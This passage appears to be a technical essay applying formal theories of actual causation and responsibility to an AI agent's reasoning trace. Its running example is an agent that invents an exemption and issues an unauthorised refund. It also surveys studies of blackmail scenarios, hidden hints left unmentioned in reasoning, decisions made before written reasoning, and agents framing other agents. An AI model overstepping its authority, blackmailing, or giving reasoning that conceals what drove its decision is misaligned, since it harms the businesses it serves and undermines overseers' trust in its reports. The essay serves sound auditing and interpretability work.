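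Halpern, who uses the forest fire to make the same point, considers this desirable. In his view, people include such variables because they care how the outcome came about, and those who disagree about a cause should argue about which model is better. That is reasonable up to a point, but it would also let someone rule out sentence 8 as a cause by adding a convenient variable. A sensible restriction for traces is to admit only variables that correspond to something the agent could write or do. This would admit the new decision in the afterthought case, which would be a sentence in the trace, but exclude V, which is just a label for a combination of other variables and which nobody could block in a rollout.

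### Identical equations, different judgements

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) takes up a deeper objection from Ned Hall and Eric Hiddleston. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim lives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, just as a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, so the two cases have the same equations. Yet most people would say that the match was a cause of the fire and that the antidote was not a cause of the survival, so no definition based only on the equations can give both answers.

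Halpern addresses this by ranking situations by how normal they are, an approach he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock. A witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning is abnormal, so the situation in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing does not qualify, and the antidote is not a cause. The modified version requires this ranking less often, since it already counts the antidote only as part of a joint cause with the assassin's restraint.

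An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has a variable for each track, all versions of the definition count the flip as a cause of the arrival, because with the left track held empty, as it actually was, the train would never arrive without the flip. This seems wrong. The same problem arises in the refund trace if sentence 3 leads to the refund through an intermediate sentence and the agent's disposition is treated as fixed background. The refund then follows by one route if the early idea is present and by another if it is absent, and the equations are the same as in the switch example. The agent's doubt in the NESS section, which led to a look-up and then to a refund the agent would have issued anyway, also has this structure if the model has a variable for the immediate refund.

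Normality excludes the switch as a cause, because it is abnormal for a train not to take the left track when the switch points left. Whether it also excludes sentence 3 depends on the kind of normality used. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* lists statistical frequency, moral judgement and convention as sources of normality. By frequency, a run in which the idea is missing from sentence 3 and never returns is abnormal, since it happens only 5% of the time, so sentence 3 would stop being a cause under the modified version. By the shop's rules, an agent that neither invents an exemption nor issues an unauthorised refund behaves more normally than the agent in the recorded run, so sentence 3 remains a cause.

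The paper acknowledges the worry that such rankings give the modeller too much freedom, because a suitable ranking can defeat any causal claim. For an unauthorised action, ranking by the rules seems better, because ranking by frequency would stop a sentence from counting as a cause if the agent was prone to the same mistake. An investigator who uses normality should say which kind she means and check whether the other kind changes the result.

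### Counterexamples and rival definitions

Normality is also needed to handle cases in which a step neutralises a threat that it created. Suppose an agent copies a file and then deletes the original only because the copy exists. If we hold the deletion fixed, the file survives only if the agent made the copy, so all three versions of the definition count the copying as a cause of the file's survival. But without the copy, the agent would not have deleted the original, and the file would have survived anyway. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. No version of the definition handles this case on its own, so he appeals to normality. Poisoning the coffee without the antidote would contradict the story and so counts as abnormal.

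Beckers objects to the way this debate proceeds, with definitions adjusted to fit intuitions about a potentially endless supply of examples. He prefers to start from principles, and identifies four that Halpern–Pearl-style definitions share:

- Structural equations can express causation.
- But-for dependence is enough for causation.
- Causation always requires some claim about what would have happened otherwise.
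- Causation is but-for dependence under some permitted intervention on other variables.

He accepts the first three and rejects the fourth. His own definition looks for a path of sufficient conditions instead of a witness. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one and aims only to show that his is useful.

In the refund example, the choice between the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and Beckers's definition matters less than the choice of variables. Both definitions count sentence 3 as a cause in the preemption case and exclude the agent's disposition. Both count the doubt as a cause when the immediate refund is a variable, but not otherwise. They differ when the trace repeats an idea. Beckers's definition counts each independent statement as a cause, and it also counts the later statement in a chain, which the modified definition leaves out. An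 investigator who reports a repeated idea should therefore name the definition she used or describe the structure instead.

### Averaging over witnesses when outcomes are uncertain

The analysis so far assumes that the refund is certain once the idea is present. Urbaniak and colleagues extend the modified definition to outcomes that involve chance. Their score, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), measures how often a randomly chosen witness reveals a dependence, rather than whether any witness does, as in the original definition.

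In each of many trials, the analyst draws the random noise, a set of suspected causes that includes the one of interest, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values. She then runs the model twice with the same noise, once with the suspected causes at their actual values and once with them at alternative values. For a yes-or-no outcome, the trial counts as 1 if the first run produces the actual outcome and the second does not. The score is the average over all trials, adjusted for how often the draws include the suspected cause of interest.

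With refund rates of 0.95 and 0.10 and a regeneration rate of 95%, the score for sentence 3 is easy to work out. If the analyst holds nothing fixed, removing the sentence makes a difference in 4.25% of trials. If she holds L at 0, it does so in 85%. Giving the two options equal weight produces:

(0.0425 + 0.85) / 2 ≈ 0.446

This score is far above the single-step effect, but it depends on the list of possible witnesses. If she also allows sentence 7 as a witness, half of the possible sets hold "the refund can go ahead" in place, and removing sentence 3 makes no difference in those trials. The score falls to 0.223, although the agent has not changed. The verdict under the original definition would be the same with either list.

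PCI also distinguishes cases where either step is enough from cases where both are needed, whereas Shapley values do not. Suppose the analyst changes sentence 3 alone in half the trials and both steps in the other half. The PCI score is 0.425 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. These scores are the degrees of responsibility, 1/2 and 1, multiplied by the whole-trace effect of 0.85.

Urbaniak and colleagues test the method on a less predictable version of the bank that turned Alice down. This bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. Without witnesses, PCI gives Alice's bad credit a higher score than her gender, 0.240 against 0.210. When the analyst can hold fixed whether Alice failed a credit check, gender scores higher, 0.263 against 0.199. Credit keeps a substantial score partly because the bank might have checked it. A fully preempted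 cause would get nothing under the original definition, but PCI is designed to give it a share. So a positive score for one of the refund agent's steps doesn't show that the step operated in the recorded run.

Weights on witnesses can partly replace considerations of normality. In one example, a person drops a match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the match falls far away and sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and starts the fire there. In both cases, there is a witness under which the fire depends on the dropped match, but an analyst can give little weight to witnesses that involve very unusual circumstances and so assign less responsibility in the second case.

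Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, for any fixed draw of the noise, a set of suspects has a positive score exactly when it meets the first two conditions of the modified definition, provided that the sampling can reach every relevant combination and some technical assumptions hold. But their guarantee for the third condition assumes that adding suspects never makes the outcome easier to change. Two independent statements violate this assumption, because removing both has a large effect even though removing either one alone has none. Ranking sets by their average score can therefore miss the pair.

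Sampling makes larger problems manageable. In a benchmark with a 60-minute limit, an exhaustive search for causes ran out of time at 17 variables. PCI kept working up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and identified the right cause about 85% of the time at 89. PCI can miss a witness that the sampling rarely draws, and in the worst case finding such a witness takes as much computation as the exhaustive search. It also needs a causal model that can generate the counterfactual runs, and any mistake in that model carries over into the score.

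## Checking whether the causal model fits a chain of thought

The finding that sentence 3 caused the refund depends on equations with a few yes-or-no variables. These equations suit examples about stones and bottles, but a language model's trace may not meet their assumptions. An investigator can check most of these assumptions with rollouts.

### Choosing the variables

In the preemption case, sentence 3 fails the but-for test because the exemption idea reappears later. The investigator could avoid this by using a single variable that is 1 if the idea occurs anywhere in the trace and 0 otherwise. The refund rate is 0.95 when this variable is 1 and 0.10 when it is 0, so the idea passes the but-for test and she no longer needs a witness or a sufficient set.

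Halpern and Hitchcock accept in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that such choices are partly subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but there is no single correct list of variables. *Causes and Explanations* adds that the choice depends partly on what the model is for.

Philosophers have a similar problem deciding when two descriptions refer to the same event. In *Causation PS*, Lewis (1986) calls an event fragile if it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner. If one gunman shoots a man dead on Tuesday, and another would otherwise have done so on Wednesday, it is unclear whether the Wednesday death would have been a different death or the same death a day later. Lewis thinks there may be no right answer, just as nobody has settled the exact boundaries of Silicon Valley. Similarly,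 if the exemption idea in the refund trace moves from sentence 3 to sentence 6, that could be the same event happening later, in which case nothing was preempted, or a different event that substitutes for it.

Halpern and Hitchcock call it a pseudoproblem to ask how many events there are. They care whether the model describes the effects of interventions correctly and unambiguously. That seems right for a trace, because the rollouts give the same refund rates under either description. But each choice of variable loses some information.

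| Variable | But-for test | What the choice loses |
|---|---|---|
| The idea occurs in sentence 3 | Fails | How much the refund depended on the idea as a whole |
| The idea occurs anywhere | Passes | Which statement led to the decision, and whether the others were backups, duplicates or afterthoughts |
| The exact wording of the trace from sentence 3 onwards | Nearly every earlier sentence passes | Whether a difference in wording mattered |

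A variable can also be too broad. Lewis rejects events that could have occurred in very dissimilar ways, such as a "talking-or-walking", because it seems wrong to say that such an event caused anything. His objection probably doesn't apply to the exemption idea, which has much the same content wherever it appears. A variable for "any reason to be generous", which would include a faulty product, is closer to talking-or-walking.

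Describing an event very narrowly makes too many things count as its causes. Lewis imagines a man who eats a big dinner and then poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison slightly, so if we define the death by its exact time and manner, the dinner was one of its causes.

The investigator also has to decide what counts as removing the cause. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, points out that the smallest change that removes an event may leave something almost identical in its place, with almost identical effects. People asked to imagine that an event didn't happen usually imagine it removed entirely. In resampling, the similarity filter determines which replacement sentences count as removing the original, so changing its threshold changes the counterfactual being tested.

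Lewis's own solution is to make many small changes to the cause and see whether the effect changes with them. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey whoever ranks higher. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

Based on this, the investigator could test the refund trace by editing sentence 3 to say that loyal customers may get half their money back. If the agent then refunds half, sentence 3 shaped its decision. The same edit to the afterthought in sentence 8 should change little. Because the edited sentence still mentions an exemption, the agent may be less likely to return to the original idea than if the sentence were removed completely. The test needs an action whose details can vary, so it would not help if the agent could only refund everything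 or nothing.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest rules for choosing variables, which carry over to traces quite easily:

- Variables should not overlap logically. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't both be variables, because nobody can set the first to false and the second to true. For the same reason, one model can't contain both "the idea occurs anywhere" and "the idea occurs in sentence 3".
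- The values of one variable should exclude each other. A variable for whether the refund came from sentence 3 or from a later sentence breaks this rule if both could have contributed.
- A variable should have a value in every case the investigator wants to consider. "Sentence 8 repeats the idea" makes no sense if no earlier sentence contains it, but "sentence 8 states the idea" does.

They also recommend checking for stability. If the verdict keeps changing as someone adds variables, a lawyer could fairly object to any one version of the model. If the verdict settles, that is a strong reason to accept it. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) notes that Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, and Billy's does not, in a model with a separate variable for each moment the bottle might shatter. The preemption verdict on sentence 3 is stable in the same way. The investigator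 can replace the single variable for a later statement with one for each sentence from 4 onward. None of those sentences in the recorded trace contains the idea, so she can hold all the new variables at 0 and get the same result.

### Finding a direct cause when everything is connected

Halpern and Hitchcock consider only models without loops, meaning that no variable affects itself through other variables. A trace meets this condition because later text can't change earlier text. The standard definitions also assume deterministic equations, but Urbaniak and colleagues cite Beckers's extension of them to nondeterministic models.

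The harder problem is that a trace has too many possible connections. The equation for the bottle depends only on whether each stone hits it, but a language model can use all the earlier text when it generates each word, so Mahale makes each step depend on everything before it. Any of the 10,296 pairs of sentences in a 144-sentence trace could be a causal link.

Researchers have tried to identify which links between reasoning steps matter. Macar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini list the earlier sentences that each sentence used, which gives a reader's view of the logic. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin and colleagues calculated how sensitive the probabilities of the words in each step were to small changes in the model's internal numerical representation of each earlier step. This gives a number for every pair of steps, so they needed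 a cutoff for which influences to keep. They chose it by checking that the selected steps were enough to produce the answer.

This affects what "direct cause" can mean, because Beckers requires a direct cause to appear in the equation for the outcome, and in a trace every earlier sentence appears there. Mahale's direct effect is more useful because an investigator can measure it. However, sentence 3 has no direct effect on the refund while sentence 7 ("the refund can go ahead") stays in place. To test whether sentence 3 led directly to sentence 7, the investigator can hold sentences 4 to 6 fixed and see how often the agent still writes something like sentence 7.

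An analyst could count a link only if its effect is at least ten percentage points, but many weaker links might together matter more than one strong link. Which links she finds also depends on which steps she lists, since adding an intermediate step can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

This problem affects the NESS test along the actual path more than the Halpern–Pearl definition, because that test requires a chain of direct causes. The Halpern–Pearl definition requires only a witness, which the investigator can test without deciding which of the 10,296 links are real.

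### Holding a step fixed

Setting a variable in a structural causal model leaves all the other equations unchanged. In one sense this is true of a language model, since its next word depends on the text so far, whoever wrote it. But text that the model would almost never write itself may produce unusual behavior, and the result may provide little evidence about ordinary runs.

Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the model by raising doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, or by suggesting a pause. Some were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote some of these by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had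 the model write many continuations at the chosen point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences mostly had near-zero effects on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100%. The researchers had first chosen the five most influential positions in each trace, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

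They also looked at how the model reacted within 128 characters of the insertion. It could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it but keep its plan, or change its plan.

| Source of inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
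| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than the other sentences, but in the blackmail scenario it changed its plan only about three to five percentage points more often after them, which is too little to explain the gap in final outcomes. Perhaps the plan changes after resampled sentences lasted longer.

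The resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific to the situation. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea, while "But I'm not sure" could follow almost any statement. Choosing sentences with the help of the model's own word probabilities did not eliminate the difference, so plausible wording alone is probably not enough.

The advantage did not fully carry over to mathematics. The model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed its plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The refund decision seems closer to the blackmail scenario, so an investigator should prefer on-policy text for that case.

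Editing a chain of thought can change the reasoning that follows even when the final answer stays the same. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text or characters often made the rest of the reasoning more than 50% longer, while paraphrasing the reasoning shortened it by about 60% for most models. A removed idea has more chances to return in a longer trace, so an edit that seems neutral could change the regeneration rate.

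The investigator also needs to know how plausible it is that the agent would have kept a later step after she changed an earlier one, which Mahale calls pin plausibility. The more closely the later step depends on the earlier one, the lower the pin plausibility. In Mahale's artificial chain, it was about 10% when the tool call copied the retrieval 90% of the time, and 1% when it did so 99% of the time. These figures follow from how he built the chain, and he did not measure them on a language model.

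The same thing happens with preemption. When the investigator removes sentence 3 and keeps the later statement out, the pin plausibility is 5%, the share of rollouts in which the idea does not reappear on its own. If the idea reappeared in 99% of rollouts, the pin plausibility would be 1%. The test therefore relies most on unusual text when the backup is strongest.

Repeated resampling reduces the problem because the agent writes each replacement itself, but the complete trace is still rare. The investigator can also compare the blocked rollouts with those in which the idea stayed absent without blocking. She should do this separately for rollouts in which the agent opened the policy page and those in which it didn't. If the refund rates are similar within each group, blocking probably hasn't distorted the agent's behavior much.

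### Influence that builds up gradually

The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition work best when a few separate events are the main causes of an outcome. Macar and colleagues found a case that clearly doesn't meet this condition when they studied hints that a model used but did not mention.

The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each version 100 times and selected 40 questions on which the hint made that wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

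Next, they placed the first sentence of each trace after the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they transplanted more of the trace, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

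Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the model was actually reasoning from a biased starting point, not inventing reasons for an answer it had already chosen. This fits the gradual rise, though they chose the traces by hand and used only one model. By contrast, in the estimation questions with a bet attached, most of the bias entered early in the reasoning.

A study of hiring decisions in the same paper also points to many small influences. Qwen3-8B read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. Macar and colleagues grouped similar sentences across hundreds of traces and measured the average change in the decision after each kind of sentence. The largest changes they list are a rise of 7.5 percentage points after a reminder that the question was only whether to interview, and a fall of 5.9 points after a remark that the candidate was bilingual.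 The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

If influence is gradual, the formal verdicts depend heavily on the threshold chosen for the action. Suppose the refund trace contained 17 different remarks in the customer's favour, each adding 0.05 to the refund rate, so that together they raised it from 0.10 to 0.95. To apply the earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the investigator has to choose the threshold rate that counts as "the refund follows".

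| Threshold for the refund | Remarks needed | Degree of responsibility of each remark |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 1 |
| 90% | 16 | 1/2 |
| 50% | 8 | 1/10 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. The degree of responsibility depends on the chosen threshold, so the investigator learns more from the refund rate itself.

She can check for gradual influence by cutting the trace after each sentence, regenerating the rest, and measuring the refund rate. A large jump at one sentence supports treating that sentence as a separate cause. If the rate climbs slowly, she should describe the stretch of reasoning over which it rose. Regeneration can hide a jump at sentence 3. If the agent is likely to reach the exemption idea anyway, the rate may already be high before that sentence. She should therefore repeat the measurement, keeping the idea out of the continuations that start before sentence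 3.

### Whether the written steps carry the reasoning

A language model turns text into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to choose the next word. In a standard model, the prompt and the text so far determine the activations, apart from small numerical variations, so no separate hidden memory passes from one sentence to the next. But the prompt can activate an idea that no sentence in the trace expresses, so a variable for whether the exemption idea appears in the text may not capture all of the idea's influence.

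Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether the steps a model writes down affect its final answer. They gave small Qwen3 models two- to six-step chains of invented facts and told them to write down each intermediate result. They then took the activations for a different intermediate result from another run and inserted them where the model had stated the original one. Because they knew which final answer the new result implied, they could check whether the model switched to that answer.

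In the 4-billion-parameter model, this happened 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activations at a random place. When they edited the written result instead, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the model's computation depends on its stated steps. But some of the gap may come from the limits of their method. Even when they changed the activations for the original fact in the prompt, the answer switched only 83% of the time, less often than with text editing.

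The smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model relied less on what it wrote. Its rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. These tasks required the model to state each step, so both models probably relied on their written reasoning more than an agent would rely on a free-form trace.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that a model makes before it writes its reasoning. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 for both models tested on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

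They also pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model originally declined to use it, but after the push it argued that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response.

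This is good evidence that written reasons can follow from a tendency that was already there. It doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the decision, because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was easier to push when it reasoned first. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 62% of its decisions with reasoning and 29% without. The written text may have amplified the push.

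*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different result in a model that can either act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, its probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same scale, no better than a prediction from the text alone. They reached 0.976 only at the end. The high early scores for tool calls may partly reflect easy cases, where the prompt makes it obvious whether a suitable tool exists.

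*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that difficulty makes a large difference. It compared how well probes could predict a model's final answer from its activations with how well another model could predict it from the reasoning written so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B long before the text revealed them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answer. GPT-OSS-120B still showed a gap on these questions, though a smaller one than on MMLU.

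Probes can also find important steps that a reader misses. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the steps a model needed for its answer from those it didn't. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, without any information from after the step. Gemini-2.5-Pro, reading the text, was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The labels came from the researchers' own activation-based method, which could have favoured the probes, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels.

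The text must have contained, in some form, the information that Gemini could not pick out by reading, because probes worked about as well on the activations of a different model that had only read the same problem and reasoning.

An unwritten influence can reach the final action through the written reasoning or bypass it, and the two routes need different tests. In the hint experiment, the biased sentences still favored the wrong answer after the researchers removed the hint, so those sentences carried much of its influence. In Montoya and colleagues' models, by contrast, the behavior persisted without the written mentions of being tested.

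For the refund, the investigator can first make the agent decide before it writes anything. If it still issues the refund in most runs, the written exemption may be a justification for a decision that the prompt alone would have produced. A low refund rate would suggest that the agent needs its reasoning to decide on a refund.

She can then block the exemption idea and also remove the line about the customer's nine years with the shop. In the policy-page example, the refund rate was 0.36 when only the idea was blocked. If removing the line as well lowered the rate to 0.15, the line would account for another 21 percentage points even without the written idea, through either an unwritten version of the exemption or general sympathy for the customer.

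### A verdict on each assumption

The conclusions below apply to traces like the refund agent's. Most of the evidence comes from open models working on questions with known answers, so investigators should repeat the checks on their own agents.

| Assumption | Verdict | What the investigator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The trace can be divided into suitable variables | Holds, if she avoids overlapping variables | Define variables by content, try broader and narrower versions, and report any change in the verdict |
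| Causes run only forwards | Holds | Record the order of the agent's steps and of events outside it |
| Each step depends on only a few earlier ones | Fails | Measure the links that her conclusion needs, using a threshold chosen beforehand |
| She can hold a step fixed without distorting the rest | Holds approximately for on-policy text and often fails for other text | Use sentences the agent wrote itself, report the pin plausibility, and treat the effect as a bound if it is low |
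| A few separate steps do most of the causing | Holds approximately if the refund rate jumps at a step, and fails if it climbs gradually | Name the step if there is a jump, and otherwise report the stretch of reasoning and the change in the rate |
| The written steps carry the reasoning | Holds approximately, and less well for easy decisions | Test the agent without written reasoning, change the likely source in the prompt, and limit any negative finding to the written idea |

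## Using the result to assign responsibility

Readers of a finding about the refund may have different questions. An auditor may want to know which step produced the refund, an engineer may want to know what would have prevented it, and the shop's lawyer may want to know who is answerable for the money.

| Question | What answers it | Answer in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Which step produced the refund? | The recorded trace, with the NESS test or the Halpern–Pearl definition | Sentence 3 |
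| Which change would have prevented it? | Rollouts with the change in place | Keeping the exemption idea out of the whole trace, in about 62% of such refunds |
| Who is answerable? | What each party was supposed to do, together with the causal findings | Rollouts alone can't settle this |

### From the step to its source

Replacing sentence 3 would have prevented very few refunds, because the agent returns to the exemption idea 95% of the time. If another agent returned to it only 5% of the time, replacing the sentence would lower the refund rate from 0.95 to about 0.14. That agent would have produced the sentence almost by chance, and a second attempt from the same point would probably have gone differently. The original agent has a stable tendency to produce the idea, so if an engineer filters out one sentence, the idea will soon appear in another.

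The equations show why this moves attention away from the step. Earlier, the agent's readiness to return to the idea was a separate variable from whatever led it to write sentence 3. It is more plausible that both have the same source. Let U be 1 if something in the prompt, the customer's record or the agent's training makes the idea likely:

E = U

L = U and not E

A = E or L

As before, E is the statement in sentence 3, L is a later statement, and A is the refund. U is the source. In the recorded run, U and E are 1, L is 0, and the agent issues the refund. Setting U to 0 makes E, L and A all 0, so the source passes the but-for test that sentence 3 fails.

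To find the source, the investigator can change one part of the prompt at a time, such as the line about the customer's nine years with the shop, and count how often the idea appears. She can also give the same prompt to other models. If several of them invent the exemption, the likelier source is the prompt, and if only this one does, it is the model's training. Usually only the developer has the access needed to trace the idea to particular training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate how training and deployment conditions produced the motives behind serious incidents. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

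There is still a good case for naming sentence 3. The source led to this refund through that sentence, and another refund by the same agent might have a different history, such as a hidden instruction in a customer's message. An investigator who explains every refund by the agent's general tendency will eventually miss a case like that. The law also assigns liability to a preempting cause even when a backup would have caused the same harm. The tendency is a good guide to future refunds, but the auditor is asking about this one. It seems best to report sentence 3 as part of what happened and the source as the thing to fix.

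A high regeneration rate may also affect who is responsible for the refund. If the idea appears nearly as often in fresh runs, a few dozen test conversations would have revealed it, so the shop and the developer will struggle to argue that the refund was unforeseeable.

### How Audita separates involvement from culpability

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system that first identifies what caused a harm and then determines who is answerable for it. The system grades the messages that AI agents, robots and people in a group send each other, not the sentences in anyone's reasoning. A party is involved if its messages were a cause of the harm, and culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

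1. Each sender signs its messages digitally. A message lists the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is meant to have. The system seals the messages in batches, so that any later change is detectable.
2. The operator defines the harm as a test on the recorded state of the world, such as a robot coming too close to a person. Audita then collects every verified message that a chain of references connects to the harm.
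3. A gate drops commands whose effects never reached the outcome. Billy's throw would go at this stage, because his stone hit nothing.
4. Audita applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and gives each party a degree of responsibility. A required message that nobody sent, such as a supervisor's order to halt, can also be a cause.
5. Audita removes each proposed cause and runs the incident again. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin. The replay is exact if the models and random seeds are fixed, and otherwise statistical.
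6. Finally, it checks which duties each party had and whether the party's own messages or omissions broke them.

A party that broke a rule without affecting the outcome is found in breach but not held responsible for the harm. A party can also be a cause of the harm without being culpable, if it followed its rules. Suppose the refund agent asks a separate payments agent to send the money, and it does. Both agents' messages are causes of the payment. Whether the payments agent is culpable depends on whether it had a duty to check the authorisation, which can't be determined by running more rollouts.

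The distinction also protects against framing. A malicious agent can frame an innocent one by sending a harmful command only if the innocent agent has sent its usual message, which makes that message a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen ran attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The framed agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in all of them, but Audita never found it culpable.

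Audita's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number held fixed. Two messages that were each enough on their own get 1/2 each, the same as they would get from counting the changes needed. Sentence 3, which needs one fact held fixed, would also get 1/2, but counting changes gave it 1. A report should therefore state which formula it uses.

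The replay could also miss a cause if an agent sends a substitute for a missing message. The risk of harm may then hardly fall, in which case Audita will not report the original message as a cause. Audita's causal model contains the messages in the record and the required messages that nobody sent, but it has no variable for a message that an agent would have sent only if an earlier one had been missing. Du and Chen say their method errs by missing causes rather than by making false accusations.

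### How well the grading works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models working together on school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and produced three sets of 480 cases. The error in the table is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method assigned and the true ones, averaged over the three sets.

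| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Single-site scoring, which changes one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita as it could be deployed, without the answers | 0.159 |

Without its duties, the rules each agent was supposed to follow, Audita did no better than single-site scoring, so its whole advantage over that method in this test came from knowing those rules. Its lead over Shapley values is modest, since the errors varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between the three sets. With the smallest of three models, Shapley values had the lower error, 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

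The true degrees come from Du and Chen's own duty-based definition of responsibility, which puts methods that ignore duties at a disadvantage. The aggregator had a duty to combine the answers correctly, so it shared responsibility with a solver in 138 of the 145 harmful cases. Someone who holds only the mistaken solver responsible would have marked the same results differently. The definition also explains why the version without the answers did slightly better. A solver that follows every rule and still gets the sum wrong has broken no duty, so it isn't culpable under the definition. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duties, the verdict on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

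Du and Chen's second test, CulpaBench, uses a simulated facility with several robots. They modelled its incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents and planted the causes themselves.

| Structure | Audita | Audita without duties | Single-site scoring | Shapley values | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each enough | 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Two identical-looking commands, one without effect | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.017 |
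| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Audita's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation is deterministic and the correct answers follow the same definition that Audita applies. The preemption row is odd because single-site scoring should fail whenever a backup takes over, yet it scored perfectly. This suggests that the backups in CulpaBench did not take over, in which case the benchmark doesn't test the kind of preemption found in the refund trace.

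The first two rows have a close parallel in reasoning traces. The two commands look the same in the log in both structures, and only the physical effect distinguishes one structure from the other. Similarly, a second statement of the exemption may have supported the refund or may have been an afterthought. But unlike a command to a robot, a sentence of reasoning usually has no effect that someone can check, so Audita's gate won't transfer directly, and the investigator has to use blocked rollouts instead.

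The results for accidents with no culprit are harder to dismiss. Audita blamed nobody in 300 such accidents, while language-model judges named someone in every run, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

Audita's advantage also disappears when nobody can rerun the incident. On 184 fixed logs from Who&When, an existing benchmark of agent failures, a reduced version of Audita that uses only the log identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for model judges.

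### Redundancy across agents

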